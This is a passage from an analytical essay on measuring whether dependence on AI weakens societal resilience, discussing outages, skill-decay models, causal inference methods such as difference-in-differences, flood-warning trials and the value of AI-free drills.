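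Switching providers is probably the easiest of these explanations to overlook. One participant in Oh and colleagues' study said they would normally move from ChatGPT to another model, Grok, before asking a person. An outage at one provider tests whether people can do without that provider, but they may still have several others.

### A week of outages in November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them (Associated Press, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, November 2026).

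Such a cluster could be a coincidence, even though it looks like a sign of growing fragility. If outages this prominent happen independently and average one a week, five or more will fall in the same week about once in 270 weeks. The chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%. Reporters also look harder for more outages after noticing two or three.

Real events reveal things that a planned test cannot. Nobody would ground a country's flights as a test, but the fault at the Federal Aviation Administration showed that a single network problem could ground them. Whether that counts as a failure of resilience depends on the function being judged. The system failed to get passengers to their destinations, but stopping all flights may have been the right fallback for keeping them alive.

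The week revealed much less about AI. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. But organisations are hurrying to patch software flaws that AI has found, and a hurried patch can itself cause a fault. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. That would mean AI indirectly contributed to a shock, but it doesn't show whether AI has left people less able to cope with one. To find that out, investigators would need to know which organisations had come to rely on AI, what their staff could do without it, and how similar organisations with less AI had fared.

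Organisations rarely publish such details, and AI providers disclose little more. Wu found that 95% of the providers' status reports omit the root cause. A short public report after each serious outage would make these accidents far more useful as evidence if it gave the cause, the length and the share of normal work that staff completed.

### Interruptions are also practice

People who lose AI for a day get a day's practice at working without it. A withdrawal therefore changes the capacity it measures.

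Park and colleagues built a model of this. A person's capability *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

where *D* is the share of work the person hands to AI, *α* is the rate of learning and *β* is the rate of forgetting. The small constant *ε* allows someone with no skill to start learning again. People learn from the work they still do, and they forget in proportion to the work they hand over.

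Suppose learning is five times as fast as forgetting, and ignore *ε*. Someone who hands 80% of their work to AI settles at a capability of 0.2. If AI is then unavailable a quarter of the time, they hand over only 60% on average, and their capability settles at 0.7. A modest interruption has a large effect because it doubles their practice, from 20% of the work to 40%.

In the full simulation, people also decide how much to delegate, influence one another and are gradually replaced by newcomers. Average capability settled at 0.127 when AI was always available and at 0.346, 2.7 times as high, when it was unavailable 25% of the time. Under other assumptions, the improvement ranged from 1.2-fold to 11-fold. However, 0.346 is still a low level of skill, and reaching it meant going without AI for a quarter of all working time, which is a lot of downtime.

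The direction of this effect is believable, but its size is not well supported. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their model's rates of forgetting but not yet its prediction of a sudden collapse in skill. Even those rates look shaky, since two of the four come from the Polish colonoscopy study and the school experiment. Park and colleagues treat the Polish result as forgetting at 2% a week. At that pace, doctors would keep only about a third of their original unaided performance after a year, but Okumura and colleagues saw no decline over three years.

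If the direction is right, people who live with unreliable AI will cope well with outages partly because they have so many. As providers become more reliable, staff will get less practice, and old measurements will overstate their fallback capacity. Something similar happens during calm periods in Meng's model, when people practise less because nothing seems to go wrong.

A hospital that drills without AI every Friday keeps its staff in practice, so its results are a poor guide to how a hospital without drills would cope. One unannounced AI-free day a year, about 0.3% of the time, is too little practice to change anyone's skill much, so it would measure more accurately what staff can normally do. The weekly drill would do more to protect patients. A health service could use both, with weekly drills in most hospitals and a rare surprise test in a few that have no drills.

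### From hours to weeks, and from people to societies

Most of the AI withdrawals that researchers have studied lasted hours or days. In the longest sudden one, Italy lost access to one chatbot for four weeks. A society that lost most of its AI for several weeks would face problems that researchers could not have observed in any of these cases.

An AI outage can create a backlog that takes longer to clear than the outage lasted. Suppose an office can do 80% of its normal work without AI, and 110% once AI returns and staff work overtime. A one-day outage leaves a fifth of a day's work undone, and the office catches up in two days. An outage of 20 working days leaves four days' work undone, and catching up takes 40 working days, provided nobody quits and there is no second outage. Some work, such as answering ambulance calls, cannot be postponed.

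Time can also help, as people relearn old methods, find colleagues who remember them and drop tasks that were never worth doing. One participant in Oh and colleagues' study thought people would discuss their work with one another more if they went without AI for a year. So a long outage could be better or worse than we would expect from a short one, depending on whether people adapt faster than backlogs and exhaustion build up.

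A wider outage removes outside help, as a wider storm would have in Burley. When one AI provider fails, its customers can switch to another, unless both depend on the same cloud company. Wu found that 27% of the outages for which AI providers stated a cause came from cloud services they relied on.

Organisations also depend on one another's work. Suppose a benefit claim passes through five offices, and without AI each office handles 90% of claims correctly. If their errors are independent, only 59% of claims will get through all five without a mistake. But if the offices make no mistakes and are just slower, each handling 90% of its usual number of claims, about 90% of the usual number will get through. Testing each office separately could give a result of 90% in both cases.

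The people tested may also be unrepresentative of those who will face the shock. Most of the Polish doctors will have retired in twenty years, and their replacements may have trained with AI from the start. Fallback capacity therefore needs to be measured again as the workforce changes.

A regional exercise would cover some of what the separate tests miss. Hospitals, ambulance dispatchers and pharmacies could all work without AI on the same day, which would show whether they were counting on the same spare staff or on one another. The exercise would still last only a day, and everyone would know the AI was coming back.

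## Separating AI's effect from everything else

Even a perfect regional exercise would not show how the region would have coped if it had never adopted AI. Anyone who blames AI for lost resilience needs that comparison. Let *H*₁(*s*) be the harm a society with AI would suffer under a shock *s*, and *H*₀(*s*) the harm the same society would suffer under the same shock if it had not adopted AI. The AI-attributable resilience loss is the difference between their expected values:

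*A*(*s*) = E[*H*₁(*s*)] − E[*H*₀(*s*)]

"Expected" means averaged over chance factors, such as whether a storm arrives at night. *A* is positive if AI has made the society less resilient to that shock and negative if AI has made it more resilient.

### Two possible outcomes, only one of which happens

Statisticians call *H*₁ and *H*₀ potential outcomes. *Problem of causal inference* explains the idea with a patient, Joyce, who would live another four years with standard treatment but only one with a new operation, so choosing the operation would shorten her life by three years. If she has the standard treatment, her doctors will see her live four years but never learn how long she would have lived with the operation. Before she has any treatment, they have seen neither outcome.

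Before a shock, both terms in the formula for *A* are unobserved. Afterwards, investigators can measure the harm to the society with AI, but not the harm the same society would have suffered without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Holland described two ways to learn about causes, even though no one can observe the same case with and without a cause at the same time. The first is to expose the same thing to both conditions in turn. Flicking a light switch on and off shows what it does, provided that earlier flicks don't affect later ones. The second is to compare averages across many similar cases, which means giving up on finding the effect in any single case. Both rely on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

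Switching AI off and on in a hospital does not fully isolate its effect, because AI leaves traces after it is switched off. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that withdrawing an AI system rarely restores the institution that existed before it, because staff may have lost skills and routines may still follow the old system's categories. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. An inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the government resigned in January 2021. A drill in 2020 would have tested an agency that many families had good reason to distrust, so the results could have differed from those of an agency that had never used the algorithm.

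A measurement from before adoption gets closer to *H*₀, but the institution would have changed without AI too. Suppose a clinic's unaided test score was already falling by one point a year as experienced staff retired. The score was 90 when the clinic adopted AI and 82 four years later. The old trend would have taken it to 86, so at most 4 of the 8 points lost need another explanation. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* (2025) recommends that evaluators report at least the trend before deployment and any change in the people served.

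### Two regions under one shock

Some places use much more AI than others, so comparing them seems to be a way to isolate AI's effect. For example, two imaginary regions could be compared by their monthly loss of essential services, in arbitrary units.

| | High-AI region | Low-AI region | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in a calm month | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Loss in a month with the shock | 30 | 20 | +10 |
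| Loss the shock added | 28 | 15 | +13 |

In calm months, AI appears to reduce losses by 3 units. The shock then adds 13 more units of loss in the high-AI region than in the low-AI region, leaving the high-AI region 10 units worse off.

Whether *A* is 10 or 13 depends on why the regions differed in calm months. If AI caused the gap, the high-AI region would have lost 20 without AI, as the low-AI region did, and *A* is 10. But if the low-AI region has always lost 3 units more because its pipes are older, the high-AI region would have lost 17 without AI, and *A* is 13.

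Neither figure means that the high-AI region made a mistake. It loses less on average if the shock comes in fewer than 3 months out of every 13. Its people may still prefer to use less AI if a loss of 30 would kill patients and a loss of 5 would only annoy them.

Attributing either number to AI requires strong assumptions. Xu, Zhao and Ding (2024), in *Factorial Difference-in-Differences*, analysed this design, in which a shock hits everyone and researchers compare groups that differed beforehand. If neither region changed its behaviour in anticipation, and their losses would have changed by the same amount without the shock, then the 13 measures how much more harm the shock did in one region than in the other. To say that AI *caused* the 13, researchers must also assume that no other difference linked to AI use affected how losses changed, which Xu and colleagues call a "strong and untestable"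 assumption.

Xu and colleagues' main example is China's Great Famine of 1958–61. An earlier study found that deaths rose less in counties with more social capital, measured by the density of genealogy books, and concluded that social capital had relieved the famine. They point out that this conclusion requires ruling out other factors, such as income and the quality of local government, that might go with both strong family networks and fewer deaths.

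Suppose a shock causes 13 more units of loss in a high-AI region than in a low-AI one. If the high-AI region is a dense city, and density alone added 8 units, AI accounts for only 5 of the 13. If the region is also rich, and wealth reduced its losses by 6 units, AI accounts for 11. The comparison also requires that the shock was equally severe in both places and that neither region helped or harmed the other. If the low-AI region lent its neighbour nurses, its own losses rose and its neighbour's fell, so the 13-unit difference is too small.

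Random outages would not separate AI's effect from the effects of other differences between organizations. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017) explains that an experiment can show that a treatment affects two groups differently without showing which difference between the groups is responsible. A health service that switched off AI in randomly chosen hospitals would learn how an outage affects high-AI and low-AI hospitals, but if the high-AI hospitals did worse, it wouldn't know whether that was because they used more AI or because they were bigger.

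### Adopters are not like everyone else

AI use varies widely with firm size and industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in early May 2026, 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with under 20% of firms with four or fewer. About 40% of firms in the information sector used it, and about 14% in retail. Large firms and small shops would cope differently with a month of disruption even if AI did not exist.

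Estimates of AI's effect can be biased in either direction. If large firms use more AI, their deeper reserves would make AI look protective, but their more complicated systems could make it look dangerous. In *Technology and Resilience*, Comin, Cruz and colleagues (2022) studied firms in Brazil, Senegal and Vietnam during the COVID-19 pandemic. Firms whose technology had been one standard deviation more sophisticated before the pandemic had sales 3.8 percentage points higher. Technology probably helped, since it let firms keep selling when customers stayed at home. But well-managed firms tend to buy better technology, and good management also helps in a crisis.

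Some economists study *exposure* to AI instead of comparing adopters with non-adopters. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses this measure, which concerns what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not workers use it. Workers' views, company policy and the job market all influence adoption, but employers don't decide when a new model becomes able to draft contracts. Changes in exposure also predict adoption better than the level of exposure does. An analyst could therefore compare occupations before and after AI became able to do their work. The method still fails if the newly exposed occupations would have coped worse with the shock anyway.

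### Multiplying the parts

An analyst who can't observe *H*₀ for a whole society can still estimate it for one function. For an AI outage, a rough estimate multiplies three quantities:

loss ≈ *d* × *u* × *t*

Here *d* is the share of the function that depends on AI, *u* is how much worse people now do that work unaided than they did before AI, and *t* is how long the outage lasts.

Among the Polish doctors who had got used to AI, unaided adenoma detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative fall of 21%. Suppose doctors equally reliant on AI perform 60% of a region's colonoscopies. If the AI failed, the region's detection rate would be about 13% lower (0.6 × 21%) than if it had never adopted AI. In a region that does 1,000 colonoscopies a week, doctors would miss adenomas in 36 more patients a week, or 144 more over a four-week outage. The study's confidence interval alone gives a range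 of 38 to 252 for the four-week figure.

The 13% loss would fall to about 6% if hospitals could send half of the affected patients to doctors who never came to rely on AI. It could instead double to about 25% if the trouble spread, for instance because the same AI also sorts referrals and urgent patients no longer reach the clinic. Both adjustments are guesses, but a drill could measure what share of patients hospitals can send to other doctors.

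The 21% is the least reliable number. Something other than AI may have caused part of the fall, and the Norwegian doctors did not do significantly worse after they stopped using AI, so *u* could be close to zero. If skill returns within a week or two, multiplying by four weeks overstates the harm. The calculation also counts missed adenomas rather than deaths, and it does not cover an AI system that keeps running but marks the wrong spots.

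The 60% is an assumption, and an adoption rate would be a poor replacement for it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. A company that uses AI to write advertisements counts as an adopter, but it could lose the AI for a month without much harm to anyone.

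### Shocks that AI softens

The component calculation starts from an AI outage, so it can make AI look worse than it is. In many other shocks, AI would keep running and might help. Google reports that its weather model predicted Hurricane Melissa's landfall in Jamaica five days ahead in 2025, which let the island's forecasters warn the public. This is the company's account of its own product, and estimating how much harm the model prevented would require knowing what the forecasters would have said without it.

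Better evidence comes from Bihar, in northern India, where Google sends flood alerts to Android phones but few people own one. Yuganter, a local disaster relief charity, trained volunteers to pass the alerts on, and a trial assigned the volunteers to communities at random. In early results from IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025), households in communities with volunteers spent about 35.5% less on treating illness than households in communities without them. Among the worst-flooded households, those with access to volunteers were also less likely to mortgage assets or take out new loans.

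The 35.5% measures what volunteers added to the AI forecasts, not the effect of the forecasts themselves. Both groups in the trial had access to the phone alerts, but only one had volunteers, according to J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*. The forecasts may have been essential, since the volunteers needed something to pass on, but they were unlikely to help people who never heard them. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026) cites a similar finding that companies' spending on AI can help them respond to disruption when the right organisational conditions are in place.

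The sign of *A* can therefore differ from one shock to another, as in these invented figures:

| Shock | Harm with AI | Harm without AI | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, AI keeps working | 12 | 20 | −8 |
| Flood that also cuts off AI | 26 | 20 | +6 |
| AI outage alone | 4 | 0 | +4 |

With these numbers, AI reduces the expected harm from floods unless it fails in more than 57% of them. The worst floods are more likely to cut power to data centres, so AI is more likely to fail when people most need the forecasts. The most useful finding is that the region should keep its flood forecasts working during floods, and averaging the three rows into one national score would hide this.

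### When AI changes the shocks themselves

The definition of *A* holds the shock fixed, but AI also affects which shocks occur. Suppose a country used to suffer two serious cyberattacks a decade, each doing 10 units of harm. AI-based defences reduce the harm to 6 units per attack, so *A* is −4 and the country has become more resilient. But attackers use AI too, and the number of attacks doubles to four. Total harm rises from 20 units to 24, so AI has made cyberattacks a bigger problem even though the country is more resilient to them.

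Reliable AI raises a different difficulty, because a lost skill does no harm if nobody needs it again. Hardly anyone can now operate a manual telephone exchange, and callers are no worse off. Suppose an office's AI is down for four days a year and staff produce 20% less on those days, losing 0.8 days' work. A more reliable system is down for only 0.4 days a year, but staff get so little practice working without it that they produce 60% less. The office then loses only 0.24 days' work in an ordinary year, but in a 30-day outage it would lose 18 days' work, compared with 6 under the less reliable system.

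Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how likely the long outage is and which skills have been lost. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that good AI output can lead managers to believe they have replaced a capability when they have replaced only its routine products. They may lose abilities such as diagnosing an unfamiliar fault or training successors. Rohde's paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. If dispatchers forget how to plan a route, only *u* rises, but if engineers forget how the dispatch system works, the outage itself may last longer, which would raise *t* too.

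### The disappearing comparison group

All these methods need people, firms or places that do without AI, and these are becoming harder to find. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to repeat one of its own experiments. In early 2025 it had randomly assigned experienced programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI, and found that those done with AI took 19% longer. The new round began in August 2025 and gathered data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers.

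More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. The raw results suggested that AI now saved returning developers 18% of their time and new recruits 4%, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR called the data an unreliable signal and thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were the ones AI helped most.

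Tests of resilience will have the same bias, because the people willing to give up AI for a week are likely to be those who can manage without it. A study of volunteers will therefore make fallback capacity look better than it is. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers cannot withhold. A hospital has an advantage over METR because it can make an AI-free drill part of the job.

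Gradual adoption allows another comparison, between organizations that already have a technology and those that will get it later. *The Effects of Enterprise Social Media on Communication Networks* (2025) used this comparison to study a workplace messaging platform that every company in the sample eventually adopted. Researchers could likewise compare hospitals that have an AI system now with hospitals that will get it next year. But the comparison ends when the last hospital adopts the system, so it can't reveal a loss of skill that takes ten years to develop.

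Rewording a survey question can also remove a baseline. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that about 9% of American firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026. In between, the Census Bureau widened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, so some of the rise may come from the new wording.

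Once nearly everyone uses AI, researchers can still compare ways of using it. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) suggests comparing groups that use AI about equally but divide the work with it differently or check its work in different ways. One clinic could have doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, and another could show them the AI's first. Testing the doctors without AI would show which arrangement preserves more skill. That would help a hospital choose between the two, but would not show how much skill the doctors at both clinics had lost compared with a world without AI.

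### What assessors could claim before a shock

Claims about AI and resilience need more evidence as their scope widens from one team's skills to a whole society. The table ranks them from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| These staff do worse unaided than they did before AI | Unaided tests before and after adoption, on similar work | A few studies with mixed results |
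| AI caused the decline | The same tests on similar staff without AI, ideally with chance deciding who gets it first | Very little |
| This service would lose a stated share of its output in a stated outage | Its dependence on AI, unaided performance and options for switching, checked by a drill | Feasible for single services |
| Outages do more harm in high-AI places | Records from many places, with the severity of each outage | Scraps from short outages |
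| AI is the reason they do more harm | Grounds for thinking that no other difference between the places explains it | Nothing for a large shock |
| AI has made this society less resilient to this shock | All of the above, AI's protective effects, and a model of how services depend on one another | Nothing |

How well an analyst can separate AI's effect on a place from other causes depends partly on how many comparison places there are. If there are none, the analyst can only extend the old trend, as with the clinic's test scores. If there is one, the analyst can compare changes, as with the two regions. If there are many, the analyst can build a weighted blend of low-AI places that closely matched the high-AI place before it adopted AI. A close match over many years makes other explanations less likely, though it cannot rule out something else that changed when AI arrived.

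Services share spare staff and depend on one another, so adding up the losses in each service does not give the total loss to society. Gandhi and colleagues note that assessors find it hard to weight different factors and work out how they affect one another, especially when there is little data on past shocks. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis concerns the total, so evidence that some doctors detect fewer adenomas supports at most one small part of it.

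### Acting before the evidence is complete

The case against acting now is that the evidence is limited and may be misleading. A government that restricted medical AI because of the Polish study might cause more missed cancers than it prevented if the Norwegian result proved typical. Restrictions could also delay uses that reduce harm, such as better flood warnings. And staff who spend time preserving an old skill have less time for patients or for learning to spot the AI's mistakes.

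These are good objections to broad restrictions but weaker objections to drills. Suppose an office spends half a working day a year practising without AI, and this raises its unaided output from 80% to 90% of normal. That would save two days' work in a 20-day outage. Judged by output alone, the practice is worthwhile only if the chance of such an outage is more than 25% a year, so a benefits office might reasonably skip it. If the same practice saved an ambulance service two days' work, and each day saved were worth 20 times as much as a day spent practising, the threshold would be 1.25% a year. Even if the practice helped only half as much as expected, the threshold would be 2.5%. An ambulance service can therefore justify the drill without knowing precisely how much skill its dispatchers have lost.

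Recording a baseline is even cheaper, and it is useful whether AI strengthens resilience or weakens it. It is also the only step that people cannot take later. A hospital can wait for better studies before deciding on drills or backup suppliers, but it has to test how well its staff work without AI before the system arrives.
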